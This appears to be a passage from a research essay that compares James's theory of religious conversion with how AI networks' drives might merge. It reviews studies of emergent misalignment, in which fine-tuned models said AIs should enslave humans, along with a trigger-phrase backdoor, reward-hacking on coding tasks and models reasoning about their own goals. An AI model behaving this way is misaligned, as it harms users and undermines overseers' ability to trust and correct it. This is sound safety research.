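The first experiments on this subject used very small networks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner anyway. In 2023, Mini, Turner and colleagues studied one such network and found that where the agent went depended partly on how close it was to the cheese and to the corner. They also found eleven internal channels that tracked the position of the cheese,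 and could redirect the agent by changing their activity. The network seems to have had two drives that context could strengthen or weaken. This supports the idea that training produces separate drives, but gives no sign that they later merge.

Ngo sums up value systematization as "grokking values". Grokking is a sudden improvement late in training, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. Their small networks learned the right answers to the arithmetic problems they had trained on, but did little better than chance on new ones. After far more training, sometimes a thousand times as much, they began to get the new ones right too. Nanda and colleagues later analysed a network that had learned a form of addition. They found that it had gradually developed a general method while still relying on memorised answers, which faded later.

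A simple general solution replaced a large collection of special cases, which is the kind of change that consolidation requires. But these networks were learning addition and had no competing drives, and a network can learn a better method of addition without any change in its goals.

### Consistent choices

Larger networks can answer questions about what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, the kind of network behind AI assistants, on 500 outcomes. These ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

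Three such choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better, meaning that they could be predicted more accurately from a number assigned to each outcome. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

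All this shows that the answers are consistent, but a network can give consistent answers without having merged its drives into one goal. For example, a network could rate every outcome by adding three times its effect on tests passed to twice its effect on approval. Its preferences would never form a cycle, even though it has two drives. The weighted sum could itself be called a goal, but it would apply across contexts only if the weights stayed the same in all of them. Choices between "A" and "B" in a single format can't establish that.

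Another test by Mazeika and colleagues comes closer. In consolidation, some former ends become means, so they checked whether models value some states because of where they lead. The test used twenty small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. In larger models, the value of a starting point more closely matched the value calculated from the endings and their probabilities. The match disappeared when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the calculation does not produce a match automatically. Still, a network with no ultimate goal for promising situations to serve could learn from human writing that such situations are good.

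Critics have focused on how the models interpreted the questions. *Frontier LLM race/sex exchange rates* explains that "which would you prefer" could mean which of two pieces of news would be more welcome, rather than which outcome the model would bring about. The pseudonymous researcher Nostalgebraist reran some of the prompts. In one, a small model chose between saving a person from a fatal illness and receiving $30, and it took the money 68 per cent of the time. When the options were swapped, it almost always saved the life. It also almost always saved the life, in either order, once the wording made clear that the person would die if it took the money.

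Mazeika could not reproduce the preference for money. The team had also averaged over both orders of the options, and found that a model's utilities stayed stable at different points in long records of coding work, which is better evidence of unity than the original test. But the utilities changed when a prompt gave the model a different persona. Nostalgebraist's results show only that wording can heavily affect how much the models seem to value one thing over another. The models may still have preferences, but a single goal that governed every context should be less sensitive to wording.

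### Choosing work and then doing it

A later experiment addressed the complaint that the choices had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten companies pairs of tasks, and each model had to start on the task it picked. In one part, the models chose which of two questions to answer, across 900 pairs. More capable models again produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle frequency.

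Some models, however, tended to pick whichever option appeared in a certain position. When the researchers left out the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. The rank correlation fell to −0.43, which could well be chance in a group of 14. For tasks from real occupations, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, with no reliable trend. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, arguing that inconsistent choices are inconsistent whatever causes them. That is fair for measuring how coherent the models are. It is less helpful here, because a habit of picking option A is no sign of two conflicting goals, so a model that loses the habit has not thereby shown that its goals merged.

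The models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a task if it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models did this more. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody trained the models to avoid tedium, since much of what users want from them is tedious. But they could not compare the models with copies from before reward training, so this tendency might come from human writing or from some side effect of reward.

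The models' use of free time suggests that context matters. When they could write about anything they liked, 336 of the 400 essays were contemplative, most often about memory and attention. When they could also run programs and search the web, their choices differed more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as fractals, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A single taste for reflection might explain both the essays and the fractals, but it is at least as likely that the two settings activate different habits. The models chose consistently within each setting, but the experiment doesn't establish whether anything unites those choices.

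Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied how consistently language models make medical decisions. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They used the answers to work out how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. For example, if missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is not an option, a consistent model should diagnose whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with such weights. All the models struggled to describe the weights that explained their own decisions, or to adopt different ones on request.

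This again shows consistency, and only within a single kind of task. The poor self-descriptions are weak evidence either way, because a network might have a single goal and be unable to report it. But they do mean that researchers can't rely on a model to tell them whether it has consolidated its drives.

### Incoherent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) examined mistakes instead of preferences. If a capable AI fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should err in the same direction each time, whereas the mistakes of a "hot mess" should vary from one attempt to the next. The paper split each model's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts, and defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

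Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always says 12. Another says 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0, while the second's is all variance, so its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and leading models they tested, errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

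The Hot Mess results are compatible with *Utility Engineering* because the two measure different things. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still act erratically in a long coding task. The Hot Mess results are good evidence against assuming that a larger network will pursue one goal flawlessly, but weaker evidence about how many goals it has. A chess player who wants only to win will still make erratic blunders in a difficult position. And a network with two separate drives, each triggered reliably by a particular context, could make the same mistakes every time and score as perfectly coherent.

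### Sudden changes of character

The most dramatic results come from training a finished model a little further. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned (in some, it said that AIs should enslave humans), while the original model gave no misaligned answers. This effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, did not occur when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it, and what the code implied about the assistant seems to have mattered.

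A narrow lesson had changed behaviour across many contexts, which looks rather like a new goal taking over. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards. In some experiments they left the original network unchanged and trained a very small add-on. At one stage of training, the direction in which the add-on pushed the network's internal activity turned sharply. This turn corresponded to a sudden change in behaviour, which adds to the resemblance to a new goal taking over.

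But a sudden change can come from switching between dispositions that already exist. A model that has learned to predict human writing can imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. If it then trains on examples in which the assistant quietly harms the user, the easiest adjustment may be to make the assistant a malicious character, who will also give malicious answers about politics or marriage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, supports this explanation. It compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and identified several features that had become more active. The most important one responded, in ordinary text, to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

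The persona explanation also accounts for why the users' reasons mattered, since a person who supplies insecure code for a class is not a villain. It explains why a very small model can show the effect, because imitating a villain takes much less ability than working out how every action serves a goal. No one running these experiments found separate drives that later merged. The results, including the abrupt transition, are best described as a switch between existing dispositions.

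The experiments offer some indirect support for the argument from simplicity. In a follow-up, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave well, and succeeded only when they added a penalty for changes in other areas. Without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the network. A broad disposition can evidently be easier to learn than a narrow one, even when the narrow one would score just as well. Ngo's account depends on this, but the result concerns what a network learns from new examples, not what happens to drives it already has.

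The old disposition also survives. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was there and otherwise behaved normally. If a malicious goal had absorbed all the network's other drives, a single phrase should not have been able to turn it on and off. The OpenAI researchers also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model.

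## Whether conversion is a fair model of that process

Nobody seems to have used James's account of conversion to explain how a network's drives might combine. The nearest attempt is You On AI's *Conversion (Jamesian)*, a web entry that applies James to people whose outlook changes when they start using AI. Researchers have debated whether human values are a good guide to AI, but how much we can learn from conversion in particular depends on how well its parts match those of the process in a network.

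### What drives the change

Alline's conflict hurt. He would leave a party to cry outside, and the wish to end that pain gave him a reason to change. Training acts on a conflict between drives only where the conflict affects reward. Suppose a network takes action A with probability *p* and otherwise takes action B, and that the two actions earn *R* and *S* points. A standard form of reward training changes the log-odds of A, on average, at a rate proportional to

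p(1 − p)(R − S).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when *p* is 0.5, so for a given difference in reward, an evenly divided network changes fastest. If A earns 1 point more than B, the rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95. This is rather like James's account of conversion. But if both actions earn the same reward, the rate is zero however divided the network is, and apart from random drift it could stay divided for ever.

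A network can therefore keep a conflict that would torment a person, as long as the conflict arises only in situations that training doesn't score. Finding two conflicting drives in a network isn't evidence that one will soon override the other.

The contrast is less sharp if relief works as a reward in the brain, since people would then also resolve conflicts because doing so is rewarding. But the two kinds of reward would still depend on different things. Byrnes (2025) argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that human reward responds partly to a person's own thoughts, whereas reward in AI research almost always depends on behaviour. Brainerd's relief would be an example of the human kind, since he found peace in a grove without doing anything an observer could have scored.

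### What does the resolving

In conversion, the conflict is resolved within the person, deliberately or not. Jouffroy reasoned his way out of his faith, while Brainerd's best efforts failed. In training, a procedure outside the network adjusts it, and the adjustment doesn't depend on the network evaluating the result. This resembles incubation, since neither requires conscious effort. But James's incubating centre grows from things that already matter a little to the person, while the training procedure makes whatever changes raise the score. Developers who want to predict which drive will dominate should therefore look first at the rewards, and only then at the network's stated preferences.

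A model that reasons about its own aims could be an exception. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines an assistant working on a long task and asking after each step what the step was for. This is useful until it gets back to the user's request and asks why it is following that. It may then notice that its aims compete for its time and that it could lose one by accident, decide which matter most, and try to bind its future self to them. Herd compares this to a liquid turning solid. This process would be much closer to conversion than ordinary training is, because the model itself would settle the conflict. The model would also need lasting memory, or its conclusion would be lost when the conversation ended.

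There is little evidence that current models do this. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals?* says that they can weigh goals in a human-like way but don't yet start doing so on their own when it is unrelated to their task. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions over 54 runs, nine for each model. Three values appeared in most runs of every model, and no model developed a value that favoured deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm. This is mildly reassuring, but it only covers what the models wrote, not what they did. GPT-4o kept the same value words through more than a hundred rounds of changes that a blind judge could not tell apart, so some of the stability may come from rewrites that changed very little.

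New beliefs could also change a model's goals, much as Jouffroy's doubts changed his. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* investigates this possibility, because a model that keeps learning while people use it might adjust its goals to fit what it has learned, without anyone rewarding the new goals.

### Where the winner comes from

In James's account, the idea that becomes a convert's new centre is usually one they already had. Augustine, for example, wanted chastity long before he acted on the wish. In *value systematization*, however, the simpler value that absorbs the others may be one the agent never held before. If a network's drives merged in this way, conversion would be a poor model. It fits the persona experiments better, because there a character that the network could already imitate comes to govern its behaviour.

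*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the most direct evidence. Nadaf had a model process the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay along largely the same few directions, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance.

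Nadaf then trained the model on harmful examples, after which 27.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf blocked the persona directions throughout training, none were. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, misaligned up to 45.4 per cent of its answers.

These are large effects, but blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour in the examples, so Nadaf may have prevented the learning itself and not just its spread. The model had also already been through assistant training, so it is unclear when the persona first appeared. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) partly fill this gap by moving a persona direction from one model into another that shared only its original training on text. About 2.8 per cent of the second model's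 answers became misaligned. The effect is small, but it suggests that the direction acquired its meaning during that original training. Whether harmful training used the direction depended on the training method.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire in the character of 100 different people. GPT-4o originally chose one of the two extreme answers 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 73 per cent after training on insecure code and 48 per cent after training on secure code, so much of the increase came from training on code of any kind. After the insecure-code training, the same character also gave less consistent answers when asked again. If Costa and Vicente are right, a villainous character taking over is only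 part of what harmful training does to a model.

A deeper difference is that James's converts usually already cared, if only weakly, about the idea that took over, whereas a network that can imitate a villain need not have even a faint wish to be one. A novelist can likewise write a convincing murderer without being tempted to kill. Researchers who find a persona inside a network have therefore found something that training could promote, rather than a suppressed desire.

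### Sudden change and reversal

In the polyhedron comparison, the solid falls back if the lever stops too soon. A network keeps its new behaviour whenever training stops, because nothing is changing its weights. The fact that it stays changed is therefore not evidence of hysteresis. To imitate removing the lever, researchers would have to resume the network's earlier training and see whether its earlier behaviour returns.

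In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the results looked like strong hysteresis, because about forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment and the second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers in the training examples were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. They also found that sharp turns in the add-on's direction, which earlier work had linked to a sudden change in behaviour, did not consistently coincide with misalignment. These findings make the case for a critical point weaker than it looked in 2025.

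*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports hysteresis in a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. One copy trained for 200 steps at a moderate setting. Another trained for 200 steps at double that setting, then 200 at the moderate one. Over five pairs of runs, the second did worse on a logic test, averaging −0.12 against +0.29. But it had also trained for twice as long, which might explain the lower score. A third copy trained for all 400 steps at the moderate setting would have separated the two explanations. Pollanen also measured skills rather than goals, and saw sharp changes in logic in only one of three model families.

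A single lever that tips a solid one way or the other is too simple a picture of how models become misaligned and recover. Recovery may not be the reverse of the original change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that, in two of the models it tested, suppressing the internal features that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably cure it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that harmful training had weakened models' performance on a self-recognition task, and that further training on this task made them better behaved. Training on another skill helped only where the harmful training had damaged that skill.

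Researchers may be able to observe something like incubation in networks. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour changed well after a peak in the size of the adjustments called for during training. Rao and colleagues saw no clear peak of this kind in their model. Nadaf found that the first training step predicted how far the model's leaning towards misaligned answers would shift on different questions up to 375 steps later, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But the prediction mostly reflected how easily any training, even harmless training, could shift the model's answers to each question. This would be like predicting Ratisbonne's conversion from knowing that he was easily influenced.

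### One aim in charge, or one aim left

A person has only one body, so he has to act on his different aims at different times, as James's President does when he leaves governing to go camping. A network can hold thousands of conversations at once and act on a different drive in each. Its "habitual" centre therefore has to mean the drive that governs across most contexts, since there is no single life in which to observe a habit.

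By that standard, most of the changes researchers have produced are incomplete. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) explains that ordinary safety training had made Anthropic's network that cheated on coding tasks behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in longer, more independent tasks. In *Alignment fine-tuning induces conditional misalignment*, a small model trained on harmless examples was slightly more likely to give misaligned answers when its instructions included its standard two-sentence description of itself (about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent otherwise).

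Some preferences reach beyond the setting that training was meant to shape. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model only had to continue the user's message, but it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before assistant training, the same network had typically given the two sides about equal chances. The assistant's preferences had spread into text that was meant to be the user's. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a centre in James's sense.

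Even so, the preferences of current models are far from unified. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reason in *Incoherent Values?* that anyone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Even the most capable models were significantly incoherent by this test, and greater capability did not make them more coherent. This counts against reading the consistent choices in *Utility Engineering* as evidence of one governing goal.

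Where one drive does dominate, researchers could test whether its rival survives by counting the examples needed to retrain it. If a network that never had the drive needs 2,000 examples to learn it, and the changed network needs only 200, much of the old drive must still be there. In a related test, Nadaf tried three times to edit the misaligned disposition out of a trained network. It survived each time, and in one attempt about 97 per cent of the structure that carried it formed again inside the space Nadaf had cleared. The rival drive therefore seems more likely to be subordinated than eliminated, though this evidence comes from one model.

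### Arguing from people to networks

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory, have argued since 2022 that people are the best evidence we have about how a learning system comes to care about things. Some people care about animals, for instance, so a real process must produce that care, and we can study it. *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* adds that values have formed out of the human reward system billions of times, in slightly different conditions.

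Eight billion people provide much less evidence than eight billion independent cases would, because they all have the same kind of brain. If the outcomes of *n* cases have a pairwise correlation of *r*, they carry as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. With r = 0.1, eight billion people are equivalent to about ten independent cases, and for a question about learning systems in general, they may be equivalent to little more than one.

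The persona selection model offers a stronger argument, because it doesn't require brains and networks to learn in the same way:

1. By learning to predict text, a language model learns to imitate people, including how their aims and traits go together.
2. Assistant training mostly selects and refines one such character.
3. The character's psychology largely determines how the assistant behaves.
4. What we know about how people change therefore helps to predict how training will change the assistant.

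Marks and colleagues compare training to raising a child. If we praise a child for bullying, he learns to be a bully, but if we praise him for playing a bully in the school play, he learns to act. Likewise, training on insecure code has different effects depending on whether the user asked for it.

They are unsure how far the second and third premises hold. Networks that learned Go from scratch became good at pursuing a goal without any human character to imitate, and heavier reward training could make an assistant pursue goals in the same way. They also describe a possible "router", a simple mechanism that keeps switching characters to hold a user's attention, though none of the characters wants this. But they point out that training grew greatly in 2025 without making the persona model noticeably less useful.

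The fourth premise is the weakest for conversion. A language model learns from what people write, and what they write about conversion follows a script, as Jonathan Edwards noticed in the eighteenth century. A model might therefore reproduce the despair, surrender and peace of a convert's story without becoming more unified internally. Its own account of such a change would be even weaker evidence than a convert's.

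Byrnes provides the best argument on the other side. He doesn't discuss conversion, but his reasoning extends to it easily:

1. What people want to want comes mostly from "Approval Reward", a part of the brain's reward system that makes them feel good about desires their friends and idols would admire.
2. Because this source is separate from ordinary urges, people can side with one desire against another, and reflection can change them a great deal.
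3. An AI trained by reward for its behaviour has no such source unless its programmers build one in.
4. If this AI wants X, then continuing to want X helps it to get X. Reflection will lead it to pursue its present aims more effectively, not to replace them.
5. Conversion is therefore the wrong model for such an AI.

The first premise is a hypothesis about the brain, and not all of James's cases fit it well. Foster's ruined spendthrift had lost his friends, and he shoveled coal for pence, which few people's idols do. We can always suppose that he was imagining someone's admiration, but that makes the hypothesis hard to test. Byrnes qualifies the third premise because language models imitate people and so behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. He doesn't know whether this will last as they become more capable.

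The fourth premise applies to a planner that already has clear aims. A drive that is active only while a network writes code can't protect itself in a chat. The premise also concerns what an AI does on reflection, whereas training can merge or remove drives whether or not the network would have chosen it. Byrnes gives a good reason not to expect anything like Augustine's struggle in an AI that learns only from reward, but his argument doesn't address consolidation through training.

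A more general objection is that the drives themselves may be alien. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares press this worry in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In response, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI can be safe even if we would not be happy to see it pursue its motives to extremes. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think that alien drives would combine as human ones do.

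### If James was only partly right

No study has measured conflict in people before and after conversion, so the analogy gives little reason to expect a network's conflicting drives to unify. The evidence that conversions last is somewhat better, but their stability may depend on other people, as the follow-up of the Young Life campers suggested. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that restrain people do not restrain AI systems. A network has no congregation to help a change last, although its developers may continue to train it.

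The distinctions drawn from James's cases are more secure, because they would be useful even if no convert had ever been divided. A network can acquire a new dominant drive without becoming more unified, and its good behaviour may mean that a bad drive has gone or only that a stronger one now overrides it. The idea that a new centre is an existing one that has become dominant also holds up fairly well. The Dutch converts began to practise a religion without any increase in their belief in God, and the persona experiments independently support the same idea for networks. The arguments that reward and simplicity favour consolidation also don't depend on anything about people.

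### Three predictions

If James's picture applies to neural networks, a drive that comes to govern a network should be detectable before it does. Researchers could take twenty networks trained separately from the start and measure four candidate drives in each by strengthening and suppressing the internal activity behind them. They would predict that the strongest drive in each network would come to govern it, then give all the networks varied training that rewarded the four drives equally. Random guesses would be right about five times on average, with about a 4 per cent chance of being right nine or more times. If a network's final behaviour followed none of the four drives, and persisted when the researchers suppressed them all, the network would probably have formed a new goal, as value systematization predicts.

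The polyhedron analogy implies hysteresis. To test for it, researchers could raise the share of harmful examples in a network's training from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, then lower it again, waiting at each step until the behaviour settles. If the network turns bad at 70 per cent on the way up and recovers only at 30 per cent on the way down, its state at 50 per cent depends on its history. The harmful and harmless examples would have to be equally long, for the reason Rao and colleagues found. The researchers should also repeat the test with more training at each step, because if the gap then closes, the network was only slow to respond.

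The last prediction most clearly separates James's account from the reward account. Two groups of networks would have drives that conflicted equally often. In the first group, the wrong choice would lose points, while in the second, both choices would earn the same. If conflict itself drives unification, one drive should come to win consistently across new situations in both groups. If only reward matters, this should happen only in the first group, as the formula for reward training suggests. If the second group unified anyway, researchers could train many copies of each network with the examples in a different order. Random drift would be the likely explanation if the copies settled on different drives. If they all settled on the same one, that would suggest that the network already favoured that drive or that it was simpler to apply everywhere.
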